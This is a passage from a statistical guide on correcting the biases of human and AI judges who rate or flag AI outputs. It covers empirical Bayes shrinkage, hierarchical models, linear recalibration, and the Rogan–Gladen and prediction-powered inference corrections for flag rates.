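Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied the method to 0–100 ratings of AI outputs from 1,394 PRISM participants, each of whom had given at least six ratings. A reward model trained on the participants' pooled preferences scored every response. Raj then fitted a slope and an offset for each person to convert the reward model's score into that person's rating, and shrank both towards the population's values. The table gives the typical error in predicting ratings held out of the fit.

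| Method | Typical error (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Most of the improvement came from treating people individually, and shrinkage added a little more. Shrinking the offsets alone, which is closest to the method in this section, gave a 7.5% improvement. When Raj held out whole conversations instead of random ratings, the full method's gain fell to 5.9%. Raj reports that it helped 71.9% of people and hurt 28.1%.

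The benefit of shrinkage is clearer for people with few ratings. Shrunken lines did better than the common line from five ratings per person onwards, while unshrunken lines needed 20 to match it. At around three ratings, shrunken lines did worse than the common line, and Raj recommends using the common line until a person has five.

Raj compared ratings with a reward model's scores and had no reference labels, so these offsets show only how each person uses the scale relative to others, not bias in the sense of b.

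### Unequal audit counts

Judges rarely have the same number of audited items. Each then gets her own weight,

wⱼ = τ²/(τ² + σ²/nⱼ)

where nⱼ is her number of audited items. With τ² = 32 and σ² = 144, the weight is 0.47 for four items and 0.89 for 36. Suppose one reviewer has a mean error of +12 over four items and another has +9 over 36. With μ = 2, their estimates are 6.7 and 8.2, so the reviewer with the smaller mean error is probably the more lenient one.

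Efron and Morris give a real example of such a reversal from a survey of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above expectation, but its standard error was 30 percentage points, and its shrunken estimate was 3.5% above expectation. The second-highest city was 21% above expectation with a standard error of only 4 points, and its shrunken estimate was 19%.

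When judges have different numbers of recorded errors, the analyst can estimate τ² by subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance of the judges' mean errors. If some judges are noisier than others, σ² should also differ between them, but nine errors give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's σ², with a standard error of about 50%. Pooling the six reviewers' errors, each measured from the reviewer's own mean, to estimate a single σ² reduces the standard error to about 20%.

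A more serious problem arises if the number of audits is related to bias. Suppose a manager audits reviewers more heavily when they attract complaints, and these reviewers do have larger biases. The lightly audited reviewers then have smaller biases than average, but the formula pulls their estimates hardest towards a mean that the heavily audited reviewers have raised.

In *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, Chen (2022) found this problem in estimates of how often children from poor families in US neighbourhoods grow up to be well off. Neighbourhoods with few poor families had less precise estimates but tended to offer better prospects, so ordinary shrinkage pulled their estimates towards too low a value. For a few of the measures he studied, choosing the best neighbourhoods from shrunken estimates gave worse results than choosing from the raw ones.

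Chen addresses this by letting the prior's mean and spread depend on the standard error. In simulations based on the neighbourhood data, this captured over 90% of the possible gain in accuracy for all 15 measures. Ordinary shrinkage captured 70% on average, and as little as 40% for some measures. A manager can check for the same problem by plotting judges' mean errors against their audit counts. Choosing at random which judges to audit more would avoid the problem.

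### Few judges and uncertain variances

The subtraction method can produce a negative estimate of τ². If the six mean errors were +5, +4, +3, +1, 0 and −1, their variance would be 5.6, and subtracting 16 would leave −10.4. The usual practice is to set the estimate to zero, which makes w zero and gives every reviewer the pooled estimate of +2. Efron and Morris also replace a negative James–Stein weight with zero, and cite proofs that this lowers the expected total error.

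The estimate of τ² can be zero even when the reviewers' biases differ. If τ² is really 32, an analysis of six reviewers with nine items each will give a zero or negative estimate about 11% of the time. The analyst would then assign the same bias to reviewers whose biases typically differ by several points.

Even when the estimate of τ² is positive, it is imprecise with only six judges. Gu and Walters's simplest formula divides the sum of squares by k instead of k − 1. This matters little with hundreds of schools or firms, but here it lowers τ² from 32 to 24 and the weight from 0.67 to 0.6. The problem shrinks as the number of judges grows. In Raj's simulations, estimating the variance instead of knowing it raised the expected squared error by about 4% with 100 people and 0.2% with 1,394.

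The posterior variance of 10.67 for reviewer A doesn't account for any of this, because it treats μ and τ² as known. Full hierarchical Bayes gives μ and τ² their own prior distributions, called hyperpriors, and averages each judge's estimate over the plausible values. With flat hyperpriors on μ and τ², reviewer A's estimate is 10.0 with an SD of 4.0, instead of 8.67 with an SD of 3.3. The SD of 4.0 is no smaller than the standard error of her raw mean. The estimate for reviewer C, who is close to the average, is still slightly more precise than the raw mean, with an SD of 3.7.

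The hyperprior also matters when there are few judges. If it is flat on τ instead of τ², the average weight falls from 0.80 to 0.70 and reviewer A's estimate falls from 10.0 to 9.0. The data aren't enough to determine which hyperprior is right, but figures from earlier projects could be. An analyst who has seen between-judge SDs of 4 to 8 points on similar work should build that range into the prior, and with only two or three judges there is little alternative.

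Hierarchical models can also estimate more than one number per judge. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) provides open-source code that estimates item difficulty and rater accuracy from yes-or-no ratings. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) describes an R package that can fit each rater's errors separately, share information between raters, or treat all raters as identical.

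*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to correct an AI judge that scores outputs against several rubrics. Five anchor items per rubric barely constrain the slope between the AI judge's scores and human scores, so the model shares information across rubrics. If much of the posterior for a rubric's slope lies below about 0.3, the AI judge's scores hardly track human scores on that rubric. Correction is then pointless, and the paper recommends fixing the judge's prompt instead.

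### When judges come from different populations

Shrinking every judge's estimated bias towards the same mean assumes that the judges are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing their errors the analyst has no reason to expect a higher bias from one than another. A pool that mixes specialists with crowd workers may violate this assumption.

Suppose a developer employs 45 crowd workers, whose biases average +8 points, and five specialists, whose biases average −4. Within each group the biases have an SD of 4, and each judge's mean error has a standard error of 4. If an analyst treats all 50 judges as one population, the pooled mean is 6.8, the between-judge variance is 29, and each judge's own mean error gets a weight of 0.64. The specialists' estimates then move 3.8 points towards the pooled mean and average −0.2. The analyst would conclude that the specialists are almost unbiased, when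 they score 4 points too low on average.

Shrinkage still reduces the total squared error, which is all the theorem guarantees. The average squared error falls from 16 to 8.9 for the crowd workers but rises from 16 to 23.4 for the specialists. If the developer relies on the specialists for the most dangerous outputs, the less accurate estimates for the specialists outweigh the overall gain.

The obvious test is to compare the groups' average mean errors. Here they differ by 12 points with a standard error of 2.7, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance. The analyst should then shrink each judge's estimate towards the mean of the judge's group, as Gu and Walters do with charter schools and other schools. With a weight of 0.5 in each group, a crowd worker with a mean error of +12 gets an estimate of +10, and a specialist with the same mean error gets +4.

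This test is weak when there are few judges. With three specialists and five crowd workers, the standard error of the difference would be 4.1 points, and the test would usually miss a real gap of 6 points. The analyst could shuffle the group labels to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one, but with eight judges there are only 56 ways to assign them.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, studied a pool of this size. They took scores that three experts and five crowd workers had given to summaries in the SummEval dataset, converted them into choices between pairs, and added an AI judge's choices. Their model estimates a table of error rates for each person without information about who is an expert, but they report that the experts and crowd workers showed distinct patterns. This suggests that one prior for all eight people would fit poorly. The model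 had no reference labels and inferred the right answers from the choices themselves, so the patterns don't show which group was more accurate.

Sometimes raters come from distinct populations, but nobody recorded who belongs to which. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (2024) describes a model that sorts raters into clusters while estimating their severity and consistency. The model assumes that a rater's consistency is unrelated to the number of people she assesses. This could fail if the most careful judges get the most work, or if a heavy workload makes people careless.

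### Shrinking towards a prediction

Group means are a simple case of a more general method, in which the analyst predicts each judge's bias from her characteristics and shrinks her estimate towards the prediction. If m(x) is the prediction for a judge with characteristics x, and A is the variance of true biases around such predictions, then

estimate of b = m(x) + [A/(A + σ²/n)] × (d̄ − m(x))

The characteristics could include training, experience, native language or typical time per item. A judge with no audited items simply gets the prediction.

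Ignatiadis and Wager, in *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation*, show how to use any machine-learning model for m. They fit the model on half of the units (here, judges). On the other half, they estimate A by taking the average squared gap between prediction and measurement, subtracting the sampling variance, and setting negative results to zero. Because these gaps include the model's errors, a bad model produces a large A, and the formula then relies mostly on each judge's own record. This protects against a model that predicts well only on the data used to fit it. The method needs many judges, because splitting a small group such as six reviewers leaves only three in each half.

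The gain depends on how well judges' characteristics predict their bias, and in practice they may predict very little. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained people's offsets and slopes in PRISM. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. If characteristics explained the same share of the between-judge variance for the six reviewers, their weight would fall from 0.667 to 0.663.

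Labels such as "expert" may not be informative either. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who said they had expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not. Local students, who were not native speakers, reached 80.8%. The study suggests that the recruitment platform's question did not make clear that "expertise" meant linguistics. These figures measure accuracy, and two groups with equal accuracy can still have opposite biases. But shrinking the self-declared experts towards their own mean would probably not have helped, while separating the students from the crowd workers might have.

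## Correcting the next numerical judgement

An analyst who has estimated a judge's bias can subtract that estimate from the judge's next score. This removes some of the bias but adds the error in the estimate, so it can make the score less accurate.

### Four ways to treat a new score

Suppose one of the six reviewers scores a new answer, and the previous section's values of μ = 2, τ² = 32 and σ² = 144 are exactly right. The analyst could leave the score alone, or subtract the pooled mean, the reviewer's raw mean error or the reviewer's shrunken estimate. The table gives the expected squared error of each policy, averaged over reviewers.

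| Policy | Formula | Nine audited items each | One audited item each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | μ² + τ² + σ² | 180 | 180 |
| Subtract the pooled mean | τ² + σ² | 176 | 176 |
| Subtract the raw mean error | σ²/n + σ² | 160 | 288 |
| Subtract the shrunken estimate | wσ²/n + σ² | 154.67 | 170.2 |

With one audited item each, subtracting the raw mean error is much worse than making no correction. It removes a bias that adds 36 to the squared error on average, but introduces chance error that adds 144. It improves on no correction only when σ²/n is less than μ² + τ², which here requires more than four audited items each. The shrunken estimate still helps with one item because w falls to 0.18, which keeps the correction close to the pooled mean.

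The last row treats μ and τ² as known. Estimating them from six reviewers with nine items each raises the expected squared error from 154.67 to about 157. If each reviewer has only one item, the audit can't separate noise from real differences between reviewers, so the variances would have to come from earlier projects.

These figures are also averages over reviewers. For a reviewer with no true bias, subtracting the shrunken estimate raises the expected squared error from 144 to 151.6.

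Correction only modestly reduces the typical error of a single score, from 13.4 points to 12.4, because no policy reduces the noise variance of 144. It helps more when the analyst averages many scores from one reviewer. Over 100 answers, the typical error of the average falls from 6.1 points to 3.5.

### Removing bias and allowing for noise

Suppose reviewer A, whose estimated bias is 8.67, gives an answer 80. Subtracting her bias leaves 71.3. That is the best guess if the analyst knows nothing else about the answer, but usually the analyst knows what answers of this kind are like. If their quality has a mean of 60 and an SD of 15, a score of 71.3 probably contains some upward noise, and the best estimate is closer to 60:

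estimate of θ = 60 + [225/(225 + 154.67)] × (71.33 − 60) = 66.7

Here 225 is the variance of quality between answers, and 154.67 is the expected squared error of the corrected score. This second adjustment lowers the expected squared error to 91.7.

Subtracting the bias corrects for who gave the score, while pulling the result towards 60 allows for the noise in any single score. The two operations are easy to confuse because both involve shrinkage, but the pull can't replace the subtraction. If A's bias is 8.67, her scores average 68.67, and an analyst who only pulls her score of 80 towards that average gets 75.6, which still contains all of her bias.

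*Empirical Bayes approach to Truth Discovery problems* (2022) studies only the second operation. Its method combines several people's answers to each question, then pulls the combined answers towards their average over all the questions. The method assumes that the combined answers are unbiased, which would be false if, for example, people systematically overestimated building heights. In experiments, it worked best with few people and questions whose true answers were similar. It failed on real datasets where the true answers varied much more than the noise.

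The pull helps with decisions about a single answer but distorts comparisons between systems. If one system's answers average 70 and another's average 50, pulling every score towards 60 with the weight above (0.59) shrinks the gap from 20 points to about 12. An analyst comparing systems should subtract the biases and average the scores without applying the pull.

A correction can therefore succeed by one measure and fail by another. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* gives the extreme example of assigning the average score to every item, which makes the overall mean exactly right but the individual scores useless. The paper recommends reporting the error in the mean, the error per item, and how closely the distribution of corrected scores matches that of the reference scores.

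### Bias that depends on quality

Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores can't correct her tendency to bunch them in the middle of the scale. Suppose her average score for an answer of quality θ is 24 + 0.6θ. Answers that deserve 30, 60 and 90 then get 42, 60 and 78 on average. If quality averages 60, her mean error b is zero, so subtracting an estimate of b won't correct the bunching.

Theil's method, named after the economist Henri Theil, uses the audited items to fit a straight line that predicts the right answer from the score:

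corrected score = α + β × score

With a noise SD of 12 and the same spread of quality as before, this reviewer's slope β is 0.6 and her intercept α is 24. Theil's method corrects a score of 78 to 70.8, even though answers that deserve 90 get 78 from her on average, because the fitted line both undoes the bunching and allows for noise. Undoing the bunching alone turns 78 into (78 − 24)/0.6 = 90, but also raises the noise SD from 12 points to 20. Allowing for that much noise pulls the 90 back to 70.8. The expected squared error is 180 with no correction, 400 after undoing the bunching alone, and 144 with Theil's method.

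For the same reason, β is a poor guide to how a judge uses the scale. A reviewer with the same noise but a constant bias and no bunching would have a β of 0.61, almost the same as this reviewer's. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* interprets a β far below 1 as bunching towards the middle, but noise alone lowers β, and bunching without noise would raise it above 1. To test for bunching, an analyst should fit the line the other way round, predicting the judge's scores from accurate reference labels.

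Estimating a slope as well as an intercept takes more evidence. For the reviewer who bunches, a line fitted to n audited items has an expected squared error of

144 × (n + 1)(n − 2)/[n(n − 3)]

which falls below 180 only from 11 items onwards. Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, describes this minimum sample as a general feature of linear correction. He adds that a line fitted to one expert's forecasts can make matters worse when somebody else takes over the job. *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997) suggests giving recent observations more weight when biases may have changed.

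If a judge's bias follows a curve, a straight-line correction will miss part of it however many items the analyst audits. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* compared a straight-line correction with a more flexible neural network on a scale from 1 to 5. With 100 audited items, the two had similar errors per item. With 1,500, the network's average error was 0.32 points and the line's was 0.36. The judge was simulated with a curved bias built in, and the reference labels were GPT-4's scores. The result shows that the network can find a curve given enough data, but it doesn't show that real judges' bias follows one.

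### Letting the bias follow a curve

Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020), in *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*, estimated such curves for six fisheries experts. Each expert had assessed 20 fish stocks, estimating the current biomass as a fraction of what it would be without fishing. An earlier analysis had found that experts tended to overestimate depleted stocks and underestimate healthy ones.

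The researchers gave each expert's bias curve a Gaussian process prior, a distribution over possible curves that favours smooth ones. In the hierarchical version, experts with similar experience shared a group curve, and the model shrank each expert's curve towards it. For a new stock, the model calculated how likely the experts' assessments were under each possible true value, then applied Bayes' rule. This corrected the bias and allowed for noise in one calculation.

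Perälä and colleagues tested the models by leaving out one stock at a time. On average, the best model gave the true value 1.18 times the probability density that a uniform guess would. A plain average of the experts' distributions gave it about 1.04 times, and no single expert did better than the uniform guess. Two of the six experts' assessments contained almost no useful information, and the model gave them little weight.

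The gain was small and depended on details of the model. One version without shared group curves did much worse than the uniform guess, because a single expert was badly wrong about one stock. For 18 of the 20 stocks, the "true" values were themselves estimates from models with more data. With a few dozen audited items per judge, an analyst probably can't reliably estimate anything more complex than a straight line.

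### Correcting overconfident ranges

Some judges give a range as well as a best guess, and their ranges are usually too narrow. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) notes that ranges meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time often contain it only 40% to 60% of the time. The paper's method estimates three multipliers for each expert from past assessments. One rescales the expert's median, and the other two stretch the distances from the median to the lower and upper ends of the range.

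They applied it to seven experts who had estimated how many radar-tracked objects entered orbit in each of 26 years. Expert 3's 90% ranges missed 18 of the 26 true values, when two or three misses would be normal. The model estimated that this expert's medians were about 2.5 times too high, the lower half of each range was about half as wide as it should be, and the upper half was about an eighth as wide as it should be. For the expert's next assessment, it lowered the median from 712 to 335 and widened the range from 572–865 to 2–1,490.

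Clemen and Lichtendahl also fitted a hierarchical model to all seven experts, which changed Expert 3's corrected range only slightly, to between 0 and 1,418. The model's main advantage is that it can correct an expert with no track record. If a new expert from the same population gave a median of 450 and a range of 400 to 500, the model would widen the range to between 38 and 1,202.

Clemen and Lichtendahl did not test the corrected ranges on outcomes the model had not seen. Expert 3's estimates also seem to have contained little information about the true counts. The expert's medians rose every year, from 242 to 680, while the true counts jumped between 12 and 823. The corrected range is wider than the span of those counts, so an analyst could have made a narrower and probably better forecast from the past counts alone.

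*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) proposes a simpler method that adjusts a judge's whole probability distribution with one parameter. It needs less evidence than fitting three multipliers per person, but it can't adjust the two ends of a range separately.

### When one correction for everybody is enough

Correcting each reviewer individually, rather than subtracting the pooled mean from everyone's scores, lowers the expected squared error by wτ². The reduction is 21.3 points out of 176 when each reviewer has nine audited items, and 5.8 when each has one. The gain is small when reviewers have similar biases or when their individual records are too short to reveal the differences.

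Averaging over reviewers further reduces the gain from individual correction. If all six reviewers score every answer and the analyst takes a plain average, correcting each reviewer individually gives the same result as subtracting the pooled mean from everyone's scores, because the six shrunken estimates average exactly 2. Individual correction is useful when different answers go to different reviewers.

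Evidence from forecasting fits this pattern. Researchers tested several corrections on forecasts that 1,401 volunteers made about 176 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country would default on its debt by a given date. The corrections work on log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, and have the same form as Theil's line:

log-odds of corrected forecast = intercept + slope × log-odds of stated forecast

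The volunteers tended to overestimate the chance of change. Correcting with the values fitted to the whole group lowers a stated 50% to 33% and a stated 10% to 4%.

The researchers then averaged the corrected forecasts in log-odds and scored them on questions they had not used to fit the correction. A single correction for everybody improved the Brier score by 26.7% over a plain average of the uncorrected forecasts. A hierarchical model with a separate correction for each person raised the improvement only to 28.2%, and it did worse than the single correction on 131 of the 176 questions. Some volunteers had answered only one question, which gives very little information about their personal bias, and averaging over a crowd cancels many of the differences between people anyway.

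A common correction for probabilities can produce inconsistent results. The fitted line turns a 50% chance that something will happen into 33%. It would also turn a 50% chance that it won't happen into 33%, but the two should add up to 100%. An analyst who fitted the line to questions about change therefore can't apply it unaltered to questions about things staying the same. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, report a mathematical result that casts doubt more generally on correcting probabilities with calibration curves.

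### Combining corrected judges

When several judges score the same answer, the analyst should correct each score for bias before weighting it. If the remaining errors are independent, the best weight for each score is proportional to 1/v, where v is the expected squared error of that judge's corrected score. For reviewer A, v is 154.67. Suppose a seventh reviewer, G, also has nine audited items but a noise SD of 6 points. Her v is 39.6, so she gets 80% of the weight. If A's corrected score is 71.3 and G's is 64, the combined score is 65.5, with an expected squared error of 31.5. A plain average would have an expected squared error of 48.6, which is higher than the 39.6 from using G's score alone.

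The analyst should pull the score towards the typical answer only once, after correcting and averaging the reviewers' scores. If all six original reviewers score an answer, the average of their corrected scores is precise enough to keep 90% of its distance from 60. Pulling each score separately before averaging would keep only 59% of that distance.

With probabilities, the order of correction and averaging also matters. In the study of 1,401 volunteers, correcting first and then averaging in log-odds improved the Brier score by 26.7%, while averaging the probabilities first and then correcting the average improved it by 21.9%. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* notes that such corrections usually make aggregate forecasts more accurate, but that questions most forecasters get wrong remain a problem.

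Unequal weights are risky when little data supports them, because an analyst who underestimates a reviewer's noise gives her scores too much influence. In forecasting, combinations with estimated "optimal" weights often do worse on new data than a plain average. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that correcting the combined forecast makes such combinations competitive. When audit records are short, equal weights are safer unless one reviewer is clearly much noisier than the others.

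The weights also assume that the judges' errors are independent. If two judges are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the squared error of their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of one judge. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured the correlation between the errors of people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, it was 0.963. At that correlation, averaging two equally accurate forecasts would remove only about 2% of the squared error. Byun and Wilder found no gain from adding the model's forecasts to corrected human ones.

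On a second dataset, forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.216. The best possible correction of the human forecasts halved their mean squared error, from 0.0104 to 0.0052, but a correction estimated from a small audit would reduce it less. Adding the model's forecasts to the corrected human forecasts lowered the error only to 0.0051. The model was much less accurate than the corrected human forecasts, and Byun and Wilder's method is cautious because it assumes the user doesn't know how good the model is.

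### Reweighting, retraining or replacing a judge

If a reviewer's main fault is noise, it is better to get a second opinion on the answers she scores and give her scores less weight. For example, if her noise has an SD of 24 points, her score would get about a quarter of the weight of a score from a reviewer with an SD of 12.

Retraining makes sense when the error has a cause that the judge can fix, such as a misread instruction. It seems to work less well on overconfidence, so a trained judge's estimates may still need correcting. Clemen and Lichtendahl cite a review of five studies in which training improved people's ranges but never eliminated the bias. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice asked 153 business students to forecast American college football games and found that less than 30 minutes of training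 modestly reduced overconfidence.

After a reviewer is retrained, the analyst needs a new audit. If reviewer A learns to lower her scores by 8.67 points and the analyst keeps subtracting 8.67, her corrected scores will be that much too low. The same thing can happen without training if she finds out about the correction and tries to compensate. The statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1971 that an analyst and a suspicious expert "may well be on the escalator to perdition". Clemen and Lichtendahl, who quote him, admit that they have no strong counterargument, but believe that most experts would prefer to have their judgements calibrated.

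Some apparent biases are deliberate. A reviewer may score borderline medical answers low because passing a dangerous one does more harm than rejecting a good one. *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions* treats such a number as a decision instead of a forecast. It proposes correcting the number statistically to recover a forecast, then using a mathematical model to choose the best decision given the consequences of each kind of error. For the medical answers, the analyst would correct for the reviewer's severity and then raise the pass mark, because the correction alone would remove her caution.

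Replacing a judge is the last resort. Brandon and Jarrett (1983), in *Don't Discard A Bad Forecast; It's Cheaper To Apply OLC*, recommend keeping a poor forecast and applying Theil's linear correction to it. This is good advice as long as the forecast correlates well with the outcome. If a judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, the best linear correction leaves an expected squared error of (1 − ρ²) times the variance of quality. With a variance of 225, the error is 81 for a correlation of 0.8 and about 205 for a correlation of 0.3. Giving every answer the typical score of 60 would result in an error of 225 without using a judge at all.

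## Correcting yes-or-no verdicts and pass rates

A reviewer who marks outputs "safe" or "unsafe" can make two kinds of mistake. She can pass an unsafe output, which lowers the share she flags, or flag an acceptable one, which raises it. Her sensitivity (Se) is the share of unsafe outputs she flags, and her specificity (Sp) is the share of acceptable outputs she passes. If a fraction θ of outputs is unsafe, the fraction she flags is

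p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

Suppose her sensitivity is 0.80 and her specificity is 0.95. When 5% of outputs are unsafe, she flags 8.75%, which is 3.75 percentage points too many. When 20% are unsafe, she flags 20%, because her two kinds of mistake cancel out. When half are unsafe, she flags 42.5%, which is 7.5 points too few. So an analyst cannot correct her results by subtracting a fixed offset. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that imperfect judges in general tend to overstate rare outcomes and understate common ones.

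### Shrinking the two error rates

Both rates are proportions, so the analyst can shrink them with a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and carries as much weight as a + b observations. If a reviewer catches x of n unsafe outputs, the estimate of her sensitivity is

(a + x)/(a + b + n)

Suppose a random audit of 400 outputs contains 20 unsafe ones, and the reviewer caught 14 of them. Her raw sensitivity is 0.70. The other reviewers' records give a prior of Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 0.90. Her estimated sensitivity is then (18 + 14)/(20 + 20) = 0.80, halfway between her raw sensitivity and the prior mean, with a posterior SD of 0.06.

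The prior is estimated as in the numerical case, by subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance. If each reviewer has 20 audited unsafe outputs and their raw sensitivities have an SD of 9.3 points, chance accounts for half of that variance. True sensitivities then have an SD of about 6.5 points, which matches a Beta(18, 2) prior.

Specificity needs its own prior and record. The other 380 outputs in the audit were acceptable, and she passed 361 of them, or 95%. If the pool's average is also 95%, her estimate stays at 95%. The record for specificity is 19 times as long as the one for sensitivity, and it is usually the longer of the two when unsafe outputs are rare.

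### From a verdict to a probability

Out of 2,000 outputs, 100 are unsafe, and this reviewer flags 80 of them. She also flags 95 of the 1,900 acceptable ones, so an output she calls "unsafe" has a 46% chance (80/175) of being unsafe. She passes 20 unsafe outputs and 1,805 acceptable ones, so an output she calls "safe" has a 1.1% chance of being unsafe. Using her raw sensitivity of 0.70 instead would put that chance at 1.6%.

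This calculation is Bayes' rule, with the share of unsafe outputs (the base rate) as the prior. The probability that an output is unsafe, given her verdict, changes a lot with the base rate, even if her error rates stay the same.

| Outputs that are unsafe | Outputs she flags | Risk after "unsafe" | Risk after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 5.0% |
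| 50% | 42.5% | 94% | 17% |

The developer must then decide what to do at each level of risk. If releasing an unsafe output costs M and blocking an acceptable one costs F, blocking is cheaper whenever the probability that the output is unsafe exceeds

F/(F + M)

If a mistaken release is 20 times as bad as a needless block, the threshold for blocking is a risk of 1/21, or 4.8%. At a base rate of 5%, the developer should block what the reviewer flags and release what she passes. At a base rate of 20%, even an output she passes has a 5.0% risk, so the developer should block it too. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and at a base rate of 5% the developer should release even the outputs she flags.

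In these last two cases her verdict can't change the decision, so her review is useful only alongside other evidence. Getting a second opinion is often less of a burden than making either mistake. If a second reviewer with the same error rates also flags an output, and their errors are independent, the risk at a base rate of 5% rises from 46% to 93%.

### Correcting a flag rate

Often the developer wants to know what share of a system's outputs is unsafe, and has no need to classify each one. Solving the equation for p gives

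θ = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It changes the reviewer's flag rate of 8.75% to (0.0875 − 0.05)/0.75 = 5%, which can also serve as the base rate in Bayes' rule.

The formula divides by Se + Sp − 1, so it magnifies errors in the flag rate more when the judge is weaker. For this reviewer, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes 1.3 points in the corrected figure. If her sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, it would become 5 points. If they added up to 1, she would flag unsafe and acceptable outputs at the same rate. Her overall flag rate would then be the same whatever the true share of unsafe outputs was, so it couldn't be used to estimate that share.

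Errors in the estimated rates carry over into the corrected share. When unsafe outputs are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, because it applies to the acceptable outputs, which here are 95% of the total. With an audit of 380 acceptable outputs, the standard error of her estimated specificity is about one percentage point. An estimate of 0.94 would give a corrected share of 3.7%, and an estimate of 0.96 would give 6.25%. With a small audit, the corrected share can be negative, in which case analysts set it to zero.

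Lee and colleagues use this to plan the audit. After a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind, they audit more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For this reviewer, that would mean roughly five acceptable outputs for every unsafe one. If she had also judged 10,000 unaudited outputs, splitting an audit of 400 equally would raise the standard error of the corrected share from 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points. The equal split would still be better for estimating the risk after a "safe" verdict, because that risk depends mainly on sensitivity.

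### Correcting an average without modelling the judge

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. It measures in the audit how far the flag rate is from the true share, and subtracts the difference:

estimated share = flagged share of unaudited outputs − (flagged share in audit − unsafe share in audit)

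The reviewer flags 8.75% of outputs both in the full set and in the audit, but only 5% of the audited outputs are unsafe. The offset is therefore 3.75 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 8.75 − 3.75 = 5%. Subtracting the offset is valid because the audit is a random sample of the same outputs, so its base rate differs from theirs only by chance. It doesn't matter why the reviewer makes mistakes, and she may do worse on long outputs or late in the day, as long as the audit includes such cases in proportion.

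PPI++, a later version, relies on the verdicts only as far as they are informative:

estimated share = unsafe share in audit + λ × (flagged share of unaudited outputs − flagged share in audit)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the unaudited verdicts. The best value for this reviewer is 0.43. The table compares the methods for a random audit of 400 outputs and another 10,000 that only she has judged. The comparison uses the large-sample variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

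| Estimate of the 5% unsafe share | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Her flag rate, uncorrected | 3.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.6 |
| PPI | 1.2 |
| The audit alone | 1.1 |
| PPI++ | 0.9 |

The audit alone does better than Rogan–Gladen and PPI, even though both also use 10,000 further verdicts. At this base rate more than half of her flags are wrong, and both methods add that noise to the estimate. PPI++ gives the verdicts less weight and gains a little from them. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that no method of this kind can beat PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts when λ is set to its best value.

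This ranking depends on the audited and unaudited outputs having the same base rate. Suppose the reviewer moves to a new model whose outputs are unsafe 20% of the time, and the analyst keeps using the old audit. The reviewer flags 20% of the new outputs, and Rogan–Gladen correctly leaves the estimate at 20%. PPI subtracts the 3.75 percentage points from the old audit and gives 16.25%. PPI++ is the least accurate, at 9.8%, because it relies most on the share of unsafe outputs in the old audit.

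Lee and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulation where the true share was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the audit. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. If analysts deliberately overrepresented unsafe outputs in an audit, they can remove the resulting bias in PPI by weighting each item by the reciprocal of its chance of selection, as in a stratified audit. They can't rely on any weighting of the old audit to remove the bias for a new model, because its outputs may differ in unknown ways.

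Rogan–Gladen requires sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. A new model may produce subtler faults, which the reviewer would catch less often. If the error rates depend on something the analyst records, such as response length, Lee and colleagues recommend grouping the outputs by that factor, correcting each group separately and averaging the results.

PPI also estimates nothing about any one reviewer, so a developer can't use it to decide whose flags to trust or how risky a particular output is. They could use the beta model for individual outputs and PPI++ for the overall rate, with the same random audit for both.

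### Tests on AI judges

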